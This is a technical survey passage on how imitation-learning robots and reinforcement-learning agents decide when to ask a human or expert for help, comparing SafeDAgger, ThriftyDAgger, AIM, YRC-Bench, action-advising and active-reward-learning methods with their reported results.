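A robot arm that is about to drop a ring usually needs someone to steer it for several seconds, so a single answer is of little use. Many robots that learn by imitation therefore ask the operator to take the controls, and they add the operator's actions to their training data. These robots must decide when to hand over control and when to take it back.

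In DAgger, the robot keeps control while the operator labels every state it visits. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that this exhausts people and also produces poor labels, because a person can't drive well when their steering has no effect on the car.

### Predicted mistakes and doubt

Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, adds a second network that takes the camera image and predicts whether the robot's steering would differ from the operator's by more than a set limit. This network learns from states where the operator's action is already known, so it can make the prediction without asking. When it predicts a difference above the limit, the operator drives, and only those states go into the training data. Zhang and Cho chose a limit that marked about 20% of the first examples as unsafe. In a racing simulator, with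 a program as the operator, a car trained only on recordings drove faultlessly once it could hand over control in this way. The operator drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic, and these shares fell with further training.

The same steering error matters more beside a wall than on an open road, so a single limit on how far the robot's action may differ from the operator's is too strict in some places and too lax in others. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) made this objection in *EnsembleDAgger* and added a measure of doubt, based on how much the actions proposed by several networks trained on the same task varied. They reasoned that operators keep away from danger, so a state unlike any in the operator's runs is more likely to be near danger. The robot acts only if its doubt is low and its action is close to the operator's. Checking how close the actions are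 requires the operator's action, so only the doubt test can reduce the number of questions.

This assumption fails for some tasks because the operator has to go near danger every time. For example, putting an object on a crowded shelf means passing close to the other objects. The robot will have seen many examples of this step and have little uncertainty about it, but a small error still ruins the attempt.

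### ThriftyDAgger

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) dealt with such bottlenecks by having the robot ask in states that are new to it and in states from which it is likely to fail.

The novelty estimate works like the doubt measure in EnsembleDAgger. The robot trains five policies on random resamples of the operator's data. In each state, it calculates the variance of the policies' outputs for each component of the action, such as movement along one axis, and averages these variances.

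For the risk estimate, the robot learns a function Q(s, a), the discounted probability that it will reach the goal if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy π. The training target for Q(s, a) is 1 if s is a goal state. Otherwise it is

γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

where s′ is the next state. With the discount factor of 0.9999 that Hoque and colleagues used, a success 175 steps away still counts for 0.98, so Q is close to a plain probability. The risk is then

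Risk(s) = 1 − Q(s, π(s))

The robot hands over control when either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. It takes control back when its proposed action is close to the operator's and its risk is below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two risk thresholds stops control from switching rapidly back and forth.

Hoque and colleagues derive these thresholds from a budget instead of setting them by hand. The operator chooses the budget, which is the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help. With a budget of 1%, the robot sets its novelty threshold at the 99th percentile of novelty over the states it has visited, and sets its upper risk threshold the same way. The lower risk threshold is the median risk over those states, so the operator keeps control until the robot is in a state safer than usual.

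A budget is easier to state than a penalty per question, but it doesn't account for how often the robot fails. The robot will flag the riskiest 1% of its states whether it almost never fails or fails half the time. The novelty and risk tests also have no combined limit. In the main simulation, novelty triggered a request in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%, so together they used nearly twice the nominal budget.

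### What the operator's effort bought

In that simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Every method started from 30 recorded demonstrations, and each interactive method then had 10,000 steps of practice with a person at the keyboard. In HG-DAgger, the operator watches constantly and decides when to step in. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger with longer takeovers.

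| Method | Takeovers in training | Operator's actions during takeovers | Success alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 60 | 2,555 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 87 | 936 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, and removing either test lowered its success rate by 24 percentage points. But it collected far more data than any other method. A takeover lasted 49 steps on average, and the operator was in control for 42% of the practice time, despite the budget of 1%. The extra demonstrations probably explain some of the advantage. They can't fully explain the gap between methods, since behaviour cloning with about 1,300 extra recorded actions succeeded only 24% of the time, no better than SafeDAgger with a similar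 number and far below HG-DAgger.

Whether this is thrifty depends on what an interruption costs. Hoque and colleagues define the operator's burden as

burden = number of takeovers × (L + average length of a takeover)

where L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, measured in steps. On the totals above, ThriftyDAgger is a lighter burden than SafeDAgger if L is more than about 10 steps. Compared with HG-DAgger, L would have to exceed 61 steps, though that leaves out the effort of watching the robot all the time.

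The user study gives better evidence that ThriftyDAgger saves the operator effort. Ten people each looked after three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 with LazyDAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger, and the players found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 21 and 18. The players also took fewer actions on the robots' behalf. With HG-DAgger, they had no time for cards and the robots still completed only 5.1 tasks, perhaps because people struggle to watch three robots at once.

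On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and the one trained with HG-DAgger in 10 of 15, a difference too small to show which is better.

### Risk compared with expected gain

The risk estimate accounts for consequences, which a confidence threshold does not. Suppose the robot in the hall succeeds if it takes the right action at the junction, and its risk estimates match its beliefs. Its risk is 0.5 at junction R and 0.2 at junction C. In the hall, its risk is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.215, because it may still take the wrong action at the junction.

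With a risk threshold of 0.3, the robot asks only at R, for an average net gain of 0.05 × 4.5 = 0.225, compared with 0.01 for the best confidence threshold. But the robot can't reach the full 0.51 by lowering the risk threshold, because any threshold low enough to make it ask at C also makes it ask in the hall, where no answer helps.

There are two reasons for the shortfall. Risk counts failures without regard to their size, so a mistake that costs 10 weighs the same as one that costs 4. More importantly, risk describes what will happen if the robot carries on alone, whereas the immediate gain from a takeover is

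P(success with the operator's help) − P(success alone)

Risk equals this difference only if the operator is certain to succeed. A robot that has already dropped its ring out of reach has a risk of 1, so it calls the operator, who can do nothing. In the hall, the risk is real but the operator can't reduce it yet. Under the expected-gain rule, both requests would have a value of 0.

The robot also learns from the demonstration it gets during a takeover and may do better on later runs, but neither side of this formula includes that benefit. ThriftyDAgger's novelty test helps find such demonstrations, but it doesn't estimate how much they will improve the policy.

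### A score that predicts when the operator would step in

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) argue that novelty is a poor guide to when people intervene. In one of their driving examples, the car in front turns suddenly. A person would take over, but the robot's policies agree with one another, so its measured uncertainty stays low. Later in training, the uncertainty is high on a curve that the robot can already handle.

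The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) learns when the operator tends to step in. The operator watches the first two runs and takes over when necessary. After that, the robot uses a learned score, Q(s, a), which is high when the operator would probably object to action a in state s. Despite its name, this Q is unrelated to reward, and the robot never receives any.

Two losses train the score. The first uses the states in which the operator has acted. It pulls the score of the operator's own action towards −1. If the robot's current policy would do something clearly different there, it pulls the score of the robot's action towards +1:

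L₁ = E[(Q(s, a_op) + 1)²] + E[f · (Q(s, a_robot) − 1)²]

Here f is 1 if the squared difference between the two actions exceeds a limit ε, and 0 otherwise. Cai and colleagues set ε to the average squared difference after the first two runs.

The second loss carries these scores to states where the operator has never acted:

L₂ = E[(Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′))²]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. A state that leads towards a likely objection therefore also gets a high score, so the robot can ask before it makes the mistake. In the driving test, removing this loss cut the success rate from 82% to 57%.

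The robot hands control to the operator when its score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores in its memory of its own driving. It takes control back once its proposed action is within ε of the operator's.

As the robot improves, f becomes 0 in more states. Nothing then pulls the score of the robot's action towards +1, and since that action is now close to the operator's, its score drifts towards −1. Cai and colleagues say this is why the robot asks less. Their explanation is incomplete, because the threshold is a percentile and falls along with the scores. For requests to become rarer, the robot must also be meeting fewer states that look bad compared with its past driving. That seems plausible for a car that now drives more safely. On a simple test road, the robot asked only near the traffic cones and a roadblock after 2,000 steps, and didn't ask at all after 4,000. ThriftyDAgger was still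 asking at both obstacles.

Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. In the main comparison, each method had 2,000 steps of the operator's time.

| Task and method | Operator's actions | Share of all steps | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, AIM | 1,900 | 24% | 82% |
| Driving, ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 21% | 58% |
| Grid of rooms, AIM | 400 | 9% | 63% |
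| Grid of rooms, ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 27% | 42% |

In the driving task, 82% is about 40% more than 58%, so the 40% figure fits how much more the robot learned from a similar amount of help. It doesn't mean that the operator took over 40% less often. AIM's operator drove for a slightly larger share of the time. The saving was much larger in the grid task, where AIM needed a fifth as many operator actions and still produced a better policy. AIM also beat HG-DAgger in both tasks.

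The operator in all these tests was a trained neural network, and AIM assumes that the operator's action is right, so it would treat every large disagreement as the robot's error. Real operators are less reliable. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled, which supports the idea that a robot can learn to predict interventions. But their correction was better than the robot's own action in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the task and person.

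Disagreement is also a bad signal where the choice is arbitrary. Suppose the robot always takes the first action in the hall and the operator takes each action half the time. The first loss pulls that action's score towards −1 when they agree and towards +1 when they disagree. Ignoring the second loss, the score settles at 0. It settles at −1 at a junction the robot has mastered, so the hall looks like the place where the robot most needs help.

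### Asking when progress stops

Several methods from 2026 judge whether the robot is making progress, which doesn't require the operator's action. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1, based on the robot's camera images and the instruction. The robot asks for help if the estimate has fallen steadily by at least 0.05 over the last 75 steps, as when an object slips from the gripper, or has shown no upward trend over the last 225 steps, as when the robot keeps missing its grasp.

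These settings stayed the same across eight tasks, four simulated and four on a real arm, and as the policy changed, whereas ThriftyDAgger has to keep re-estimating its thresholds. After two rounds of training on the real arm, with 20 test runs per task, Reward-DAgger's policies succeeded more often than ThriftyDAgger's in three tasks: 80% against 55% at stacking blocks, 40% against 25% at putting a marker in a cup, and 90% against 80% at clearing a basket. In the fourth, moving bread from a toaster to a bowl, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in one more run than Reward-DAgger's. Li and colleagues observed that ThriftyDAgger often interrupted runs that were going well.

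A robot that waits for evidence of failure may repeat a bad grasp for several seconds before it asks, and if a mistake is irreversible, it asks too late. Li and colleagues suggest adding a model that predicts failures.

A robot that is still learning can sometimes benefit from asking later. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) tested operator takeovers at six fixed times in a drawer-opening task, training a policy on the same amount of operator data for each. The policy succeeded 42% of the time when the operator took over immediately and 78% when the operator took over at step 80. A likely reason is that a later takeover shows how to recover from a situation the robot got itself into, while an immediate one yields another ordinary demonstration. The value of a takeover during learning therefore depends on what its demonstration will teach as well as on the mistake it prevents.

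The operator can be an AI agent instead of a person. In a proof of concept in *EqC* (2026), a robot folding clothes raised an alarm when its behaviour looked inconsistent, and an AI agent running on GPT-6 Astra took over and finished the job. The robot could then learn from the recovery. Using an AI agent as the operator changes the burden of asking but doesn't determine when asking is worthwhile.

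### Query rules trained by reinforcement learning

An agent can also learn a query rule from experience by treating asking as one of its actions. It gets a reward for doing the task and a penalty for asking. In each situation, it learns the long-term values of asking and of continuing without asking, and picks the action with the higher value. The difference between the two values plays the same role as expected gain minus the penalty for asking, but the agent estimates it from past outcomes, without planning or a prior over rewards.

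With enough trips, this approach would also correct the robot's timing in the hall, because the learned value of carrying on includes the chance to ask later.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to expected gain. The robot explores tunnels and rough ground, and the operator helps by marking a point for it to head to. A network trained on 134 recorded runs has three outputs. One gives the values of asking and not asking, and the other two predict how much progress the robot would make alone and with the operator's help. These two predictions roughly correspond to the two probabilities in the gain from a takeover.

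After training, the robot asked mostly in states where it expected to make little progress alone, and among those it asked more when it expected help to work. A simpler rule that applied thresholds to these two predictions did less well. With simulated expert operators, the robot explored 219 square metres using the simpler rule, 232 using the full method and 199 using an alarm that went off whenever the robot seemed stuck.

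The team then had 20 people, most of them novices, supervise a real four-legged robot while checking its photographs. In ten minutes the robot explored 678 square metres with the learned rule, 596 with the alarm and 569 with no alerts. With the learned rule, it asked 10.7 times on average, compared with 17.0 with the alarm, and 63% of its requests led to progress, compared with 47%. Participants also rated their workload lowest with the learned rule.

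The rewards in this system only roughly capture the idea behind it. A step with progress earns 1 point, while a request that leads to successful help earns between 6 and 11, with nothing deducted for the operator's time. The reward also counts all the progress that follows an intervention, even progress the robot would have made without it. To check this, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations with and without help and found that help added 7.7 square metres on average. This supports the rule's requests in general, but the comparison was made afterwards and isn't part of the training signal.

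Other rules of this kind do put a price on each question. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a small controller decides whether an AI agent should consult a stronger model or stay silent. It pays a fixed penalty,

κ = λ · c̄/Δ

where c̄ is the average cost of one consultation and Δ is the cost of consulting at every opportunity in a task. If a task has 20 opportunities and λ is 0.1, each consultation costs 0.005 units of reward, and consulting every time costs 0.1. The controller trained on only about 150 to 160 episodes per benchmark, which is feasible because it learns a single yes-or-no choice while both models stay fixed.

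*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) trains an agent to ask questions when it writes software or database queries from incomplete instructions. The agent is rewarded for asking about missing information and, at the end, for how much of that information its questions covered. Training on 120 tasks improved its questions, and the improvement carried over from one kind of work to the other. Better questions were also associated with more completed tasks. But the reward doesn't measure expected gain, because a missing detail may hardly affect the result.

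All these rules require experience of asking, or at least records of it, and an agent working with a new operator in a new setting has neither.

### YRC-Bench

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this case, which they call "yield and request control" (YRC). The agent, called the novice, has mastered its training tasks alone, without interacting with the operator. In the test, it gets harder or unfamiliar tasks and an operator who is good at them. At each step, a query rule decides which of the two acts, including when the novice takes control back.

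The benchmark has 19 environments (3 grid worlds, 11 video games and 5 robot-arm tasks), and its operators are programs. In one environment, the novice learns to find a key and open a door on a 5-by-5 grid and is then tested on an 8-by-8 grid.

A rule's score is the task reward minus a penalty for each step the operator takes. The penalty per step is α · R̄, where R̄ is the average reward per step when the operator does the whole task. If the operator earns 10 in 20 steps, R̄ is 0.5. At α = 0.4 the penalty is 0.2 per step, so a novice that always yields scores 10 − 20 × 0.2 = 6. At α = 1 it scores 0. If the novice earns 4 alone, always yielding scores higher than never yielding when α is below 0.6.

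Danesh and colleagues score each rule at several values of α, the penalty for yielding, and take the area under the resulting curve. They define a rule as taking the state and the novice's internal signals as input, but not α, so it yields equally often at every penalty. An expected-gain rule would yield less often as the penalty rose, an advantage that a fixed rule can't show.

Even a simple threshold needs tuning, and the novice can't tune it on tasks and an operator it has never seen. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the test on the training tasks. The novice acts as the operator, and a deliberately undertrained copy acts as the novice. They then use the candidate rule for asking that does best in the simulation. This requires a rough estimate of how badly the novice will do in the test, and the researchers left out environments they couldn't simulate realistically.

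They trained and evaluated more than 2,600 policies from 23 methods. The simplest methods always yielded, never yielded or yielded at random half the time. Another yielded at random with a probability tuned in the rehearsal. Five used the novice's confidence, such as the probability of its most likely action or the gap in probability between its top two. Others used a novelty detector called Deep SVDD, which learns to map familiar states into a small region and flags whatever falls outside it. The last group learned a rule by reinforcement learning with the real operator on the test tasks. This makes comparison with the other methods unfair, but it shows roughly how well a rule could do.

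No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) similarly found that methods that consult an existing controller during reinforcement learning each did best on one type of task and failed predictably on others.

Random yielding with a tuned probability was among the strongest methods and beat more elaborate ones in several environments. In the robot's trip, asking at random in each state and using a confidence threshold both net at most 0.01. If confidence doesn't indicate where help is valuable, a threshold on it does little better than asking at random at a well-chosen rate.

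Confidence was still the better of the two uncertainty signals, significantly outperforming the novelty detector in 10 of the 19 environments, mainly the video games and robot-arm tasks. A state can look new without being hard, as when a familiar block has a new colour. But Danesh and colleagues used the detector's default settings, so tuning it might close some of the gap.

The rules learned under test conditions did much better than the best legitimate method in 10 environments. The gap was widest in the robot-arm tasks, where even the weakest of these learned rules beat every legitimate one. But choosing thresholds under test conditions brought little improvement in most environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that the rehearsal works and that the threshold rules are too simple, because a single cut-off on a single score can't express a good plan for sharing control. The comparison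 doesn't fully prove this, because the learned rules were more flexible but had also been trained with the real operator, and the experiment doesn't separate the two advantages.

In 15 environments, the learned rules did better when they were given the state than when they were given only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. A novice that has only practised alone may have no clear internal sign of when it needs help. Even a perfect measure of its uncertainty would leave out how serious a mistake would be and whether the operator would do any better.

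None of the 23 methods was an expected-gain rule, so the benchmark can't show how well one would have done. Such a rule would be hard to build for this setting because the novice has no prior over what the operator will do and no model of the test tasks. The agent could instead use the rehearsal to start the weak and strong players from the same state, compare their total rewards, and learn to predict the difference. That would estimate the gain from yielding if the rehearsal resembled the test.

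## Interactive reinforcement learning

In interactive reinforcement learning, the agent can also learn what works from its own rewards, so an operator's answer is worth only what the agent would otherwise lose by learning through trial and error.

Suppose the robot makes 100 trips and the right actions at the junctions never change. If it never sees its rewards, a mistaken belief about junction C reduces its reward by 4 on each of about 95 visits. The belief is wrong with probability 0.2, so the expected gain from learning the right action is 0.2 × 4 × 95 = 76. If the robot does see its rewards, it learns on its first visit to C whether it chose well. It can then make the mistake only once, so the expected gain from asking is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

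| Question asked before the first trip | Value over 100 trips, rewards hidden | Value over 100 trips, rewards visible |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 0 |
| Junction R | 25 | 4.97 |
| Junction C | 76 | 0.8 |

Visible rewards also change which question is better. When rewards are hidden, the question about C is better because the robot goes there 19 times as often as it goes to R. When rewards are visible, the question about R is better because a single mistake there loses more reward. How often the robot visits a junction then hardly matters, as long as it gets there at some point, and it has a 99.4% chance of reaching R within 100 trips.

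An agent that applied the expected-gain rule but ignored what it would learn from its rewards would value the answer about C at 76, almost a hundred times too much. The true value depends on how easily the robot can recognize a mistake from its rewards. If the rewards were so noisy that it needed ten visits to notice a mistake, the answer would be worth about 8.

An operator can help an interactive reinforcement learning agent by naming the right action, judging what the agent has just done, or supplying a reward it couldn't otherwise observe.

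### Advice on actions

An agent that learns by trial and error usually keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-term value of each action in each state. Clouse's Ask for Help, a method from 1996, uses these estimates to decide when to request advice. The agent asks when the gap between its highest and lowest estimates is below a threshold:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a) < threshold

A small gap can mean that the agent hasn't yet learned which action is better, or that the two are equally good. With a threshold of 1, the robot asks at R, where its two actions start with the same average value of 5, and the answer widens the gap to 10. In the hall the gap stays at 0, so the robot asks on all 100 trips and incurs 50 in penalties without gaining anything. At C the gap starts at 2.4, so the robot never asks.

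*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) lets the teacher decide when to give advice. The teacher is an agent that has already learned the task and can give advice only a limited number of times. It calculates the same gap from its own estimates, but it advises when the gap is large. This works because the teacher's estimates are already accurate, so a large gap means that a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. For a teacher who knows the robot's task, the gap is 0 in the hall, 4 at C and 10 at R, so the teacher never uses any advice in the hall. In the video game Pac-Man, students learned faster when the teacher saved its advice for important states than when it used all of it at the start. A teacher who can see what the student is about to do can save more advice by giving it only when the student would otherwise make a mistake.

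The drawback is that the teacher has to watch all the time. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) splits the decision between student and teacher. The student first decides whether to call for attention, for example with Clouse's test. The teacher then looks at the state and decides whether to give advice. This took less of the teacher's attention than constant monitoring, and students learned about as well. In the robot's hall, the teacher would save its advice but would still have to look up 100 times.

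*Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) replaces the gap with a measure of what the student hasn't learned yet. The student's network has several output heads that each estimate the value of every action. Their estimates start out different and converge with more data, and the student asks when they vary too much. In the hall, the heads would eventually all give both actions the same value, so the robot would stop asking. The measure still doesn't show whether an answer would change what the student does, or how much that would matter.

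### Putting a price on advice

The closest relative of the expected-gain rule in this setting is a 2026 method that decides when a learning agent should consult a language model. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, have the agent predict the replies it might get. For each one, it works out what it would actually do, which may be to reject the advice. It averages the values of these outcomes and subtracts the value of carrying on without advice. If Δ is the resulting estimate, β a margin for error in it and c the price of a call, the agent asks when

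Δ − β ≥ c

They tested the rule in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds where an agent follows simple instructions. The first task was to go to an object. The scores below are averages over 20 repetitions of 60 episodes, with the smaller of two language models as adviser.

| When the agent asks | Calls | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.093 |
| Always | 3,408 | 0.056 |
| When uncertain | 557 | 0.087 |
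| When Δ exceeds the price, with no margin | 139 | 0.117 |
| When Δ exceeds the price by the margin | 75 | 0.122 |

Always asking was worse than never asking, because the language model's mediocre suggestions kept overriding a policy that was improving on its own. The uncertainty rule had the same problem to a lesser degree. The value-based rule helped. Using a larger language model gave nearly the same results. In a second task, the value-based rule brought no benefit, and the agent still made about 60 calls.

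Shihab and colleagues then tested whether the rule had picked good moments to ask or had only asked about the right number of times. They compared it with two simpler rules that made the same number of calls, one at random times and the other early. Across the four combinations of two tasks and two language models, the value-based rule clearly beat random timing in only one and never clearly beat asking early. Its lead over never asking also shrank in a longer run and was no longer statistically significant after 500 episodes. This fits the idea that advice competes with trial and error, since advice helps most before the agent has learned much, but the longer run also used a slower exploration schedule.

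The weak point seems to be the estimate of Δ. In a small test world where the researchers could calculate the true value of each question, the rule closed 47% of the gap between never asking and perfect advice. It asked 0.12 times per episode, compared with 7.8 for an agent that always asked. In BabyAI, the agent had to learn its estimates while learning the task. The margin needed for a mathematical guarantee was 2.14, more than any question could be worth, so an agent that used it never asked.

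Uncertainty can be equally unhelpful when everything is unfamiliar. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and let them consult a language model when uncertain. They measured uncertainty by running the agent's network 100 times with random parts switched off, then adding the disagreement between runs to the average entropy of the action probabilities. The entropy term stays high wherever several routes are equally good, which is the same problem as in the hall example.

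The advice made no real difference on new maps of the size the agent had trained on. On 8-by-8 maps, the agent scored 0.79 alone and 0.71 with one of the language models. Agents trained on 8-by-8 maps scored about 0 alone when they had to cross smaller maps, but with a language model of 32 billion parameters they scored 0.95 on 4-by-4 maps and 0.58 on 7-by-7 maps. With models of between 3 and 14 billion parameters, they scored at most 0.07.

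In these transfer tests the agent consulted the model at every step, so the uncertainty threshold did not rule out any queries. Monteiro and colleagues credit the combination of agent and model, since the prompt included the agent's proposed action and the models had failed alone on the same-size test maps. That may be right, but the result concerns the adviser and the prompt. The agent was just as uncertain with the useless advisers as with the good ones, and its rule for asking could not distinguish them.

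### An expert that is always available

Many industrial systems come with a working controller, such as a hand-tuned program that keeps liquid in a set of tanks at the right level. A learning agent can query this controller at every step without penalty, so the decision is whether to take the controller's action or the agent's own.

Berthelot and colleagues compared five ways of using such an expert, all built on the same learning algorithm, on four continuous-control tasks. The table gives the final scores on three of the tasks. The expert was weak at flying the aircraft and at making the simulated cheetah run, but it controlled the tanks almost as well as an agent that learned without it.

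| How the agent uses the expert | Aircraft | Tanks | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −6,099 | 243.1 | 667 |
| Takes whichever action it rates higher (IBRL) | 9,536 | 239.4 | 814 |
| Expert starts each episode and hands over ever earlier (JSRL-curriculum) | 9,291 | 239.0 | 818 |
| Expert controls the first part of training (JSRL-training-time) | 9,651 | 237.2 | 774 |
| Adds a limited correction to the expert's action (Residual SAC) | 3,211 | 250.4 | 739 |
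| Chooses at random, favouring the action it rates higher (EDGE) | 9,409 | 242.7 | 751 |

No method won on every task, and the losses have identifiable causes. An IBRL agent takes the expert's action wherever it looks better than its own. The agent then gets no new evidence about its own action, so its policy trains on outdated estimates of that action. On the tanks, where the expert's action nearly always looked better, IBRL ended up slightly below an agent with no expert. This did not happen on the fourth task, a glass furnace, where the expert reached 80% of the score of plain reinforcement learning instead of 98%.

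Residual SAC can depart from the expert only by a limited amount. This was an advantage on the tanks, because the agent matched the expert from its first step. But the error in the aircraft's controller was larger than the correction allowed, so more training would not have helped.

JSRL-training-time had the best aircraft score, but it depends on the quality of its early data. When Berthelot and colleagues detuned the aircraft's controller, the score fell to −6,590, below that of an agent with no expert. They recommend EDGE or JSRL-curriculum for such cases because both keep consulting the expert throughout training. EDGE did better in this test, but its score still fell to a poor −4,745.

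The blind spot is a problem for query rules too. An agent that always follows advice when it looks better will learn what the adviser's action earns and nothing about its own. EDGE avoids this by always leaving some chance of trying its own action. With L(a) as a cautious estimate of an action's value, it follows the expert with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(L(expert's action) − L(own action)) / τ))

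where a larger τ makes the choice more random. The difference in the exponent is an estimate of what the agent would gain by taking the expert's action now. Some of the time the agent gives up that gain so that it can go on learning.

### Feedback on what the agent has done

In TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict these signals and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't add up future approval, because the person has presumably already considered the action's later consequences. People react with a delay, so TAMER spreads each signal over the last few actions.

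COACH starts from the observation that people judge an agent against its own recent behaviour. They praise a beginner for something they would ignore or criticise in an expert. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, who published the method in 2017, therefore treat a signal as an estimate of the action's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of the agent's current policy from state s. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. If praise dries up as the agent improves, the agent doesn't take the silence to mean that its actions have become worse.

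Policy shaping, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues proposed in 2013, treats each signal as evidence about which action is best. If the person is right with probability p, and an action has received d more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is optimal, judged by the labels alone, is

p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d)

With p = 0.8, one net "right" label gives a probability of 0.8 and two give 0.94. The agent multiplies these probabilities by the ones it has learned from its own rewards, then rescales the products.

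In these methods the person usually chooses when to give feedback, so the agent has no query rule. It could have one based on expected gain, which can be calculated from the policy-shaping formula. Suppose the robot could ask an operator who is right 80% of the time to judge its favoured action at C once. A "wrong" label would lower the action's probability from 0.8 to 0.5, leaving the robot indifferent between the two actions, and a "right" label would confirm the choice. One judgement therefore has an expected gain of 0, and the robot needs at least two before feedback can improve its choice. At R, where the probability starts at 0.5, one judgement raises the robot's chance of choosing correctly to 0.8, so the expected gain is 0.3 × 10 = 3 on that visit.

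### Paying to see a reward

In some tasks the agent earns a reward but can't see it unless someone measures it. In a clinical trial, for instance, the reward is how well the patient does, which takes an expensive test to measure. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that chooses at every step whether to pay a fixed price c to see the reward for its current action. The reward counts towards the agent's total whether or not the agent sees it.

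They began with a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown average rewards. A common approach is optimism, treating an option as good until its rewards show otherwise. The agent can't use optimism to decide when to observe a reward, because observing always earns it c less than choosing the same option without observing, even though an agent that never observes rewards learns nothing.

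Valuing one label at a time doesn't work well either. A single extra observation rarely changes which option looks best, so its expected gain is close to 0 and the agent stops paying too early. The same thing happened with the bridge and the gate, where neither fact was useful alone. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate m, the number of labels it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best one. The agent pays if

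c · m < α · (expected loss from committing to the best option now)

where α is a setting that makes it more or less willing to pay. This rule never quite beat the best of its rivals, but it coped better with changes in price. An agent should do all its paying at the start. If a label isn't worth buying now, it will be worth even less later, when the agent knows no more and has fewer rounds left in which to use it.

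In an MDP, the agent also has to decide which rewards to buy. Krueger and colleagues give it the transitions and set the number of labels for each state and action to

N(s, a) = k · E · VOI(s, a) / c

Here E is the number of episodes left, k controls how readily the agent queries, and VOI(s, a) is the expected gain per episode from knowing that reward exactly. VOI has two versions. The greedy version compares the agent with its current knowledge to the same agent if it also knew this reward. The omniscient version compares an agent that knows every reward except this one to an agent that knows them all.

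The greedy and omniscient values can differ completely. In the bridge and gate example, the greedy value of each fact is 0, but the omniscient value of each is 1, because an agent that already knows one fact gains 1 on average from learning the other. The omniscient value therefore includes the benefit of facts that are useful only together, but it counts that benefit twice, since both facts together are worth only 1.

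The formula tends to set N too high. At k = 1, the setting used in the experiments, buying all N labels would cost N · c = E · VOI, the entire value of the information, so the agent would gain nothing overall. For junction C, with 100 trips left and labels at 0.5 each, N is 100 × 0.76 / 0.5 = 152. The robot will visit C only about 95 times, and one label would be enough because its rewards aren't noisy.

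Some rewards are never worth querying because the agent will collect them whatever it does. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so a reward for being in that position can't help a player choose between moves. Krueger and colleagues built a test environment to illustrate this, with a long corridor that ends in a fork. Every route runs along the corridor, so only the rewards at the ends of the two branches can affect a decision. An agent that queries every state a fixed number of times wastes most of its queries in the corridor, where an agent that calculates the value of information (VOI) would find that labels are worth 0.

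The experiments ran for 4,096 episodes with prices of 1 and 10. In the forked world the VOI methods did best, as expected. In a ten-state chain with a reward only at the end, they collected more reward than a simpler method but spent so much on labels that their net reward was lower. The simpler method used simulations to choose one number of labels for all states, and updated that number every episode. Results in a small grid resembled those in the chain. The VOI methods also bought too few of their labels early on, when labels are most useful. They estimated a label's value from a single sampled environment at a time, and in many samples a reward that matters looks irrelevant. When labels were expensive, an agent that never paid did remarkably well in the chain, probably because the task was hard and its prior was optimistic. Krueger and colleagues caution that these results do not rigorously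 test the methods.

### Rewards that are visible only sometimes

In that model, the agent always receives the label it requests. In practice, the operator may have left the room, or a sensor may cover only part of the building. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes such cases by adding a second process, the monitor, to the usual MDP. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, and it determines whether the agent sees the reward it has earned. Asking for a label is one possible monitor action. Others might be fetching a measuring device or going to find the operator, so an agent may need several steps before it can see any reward.

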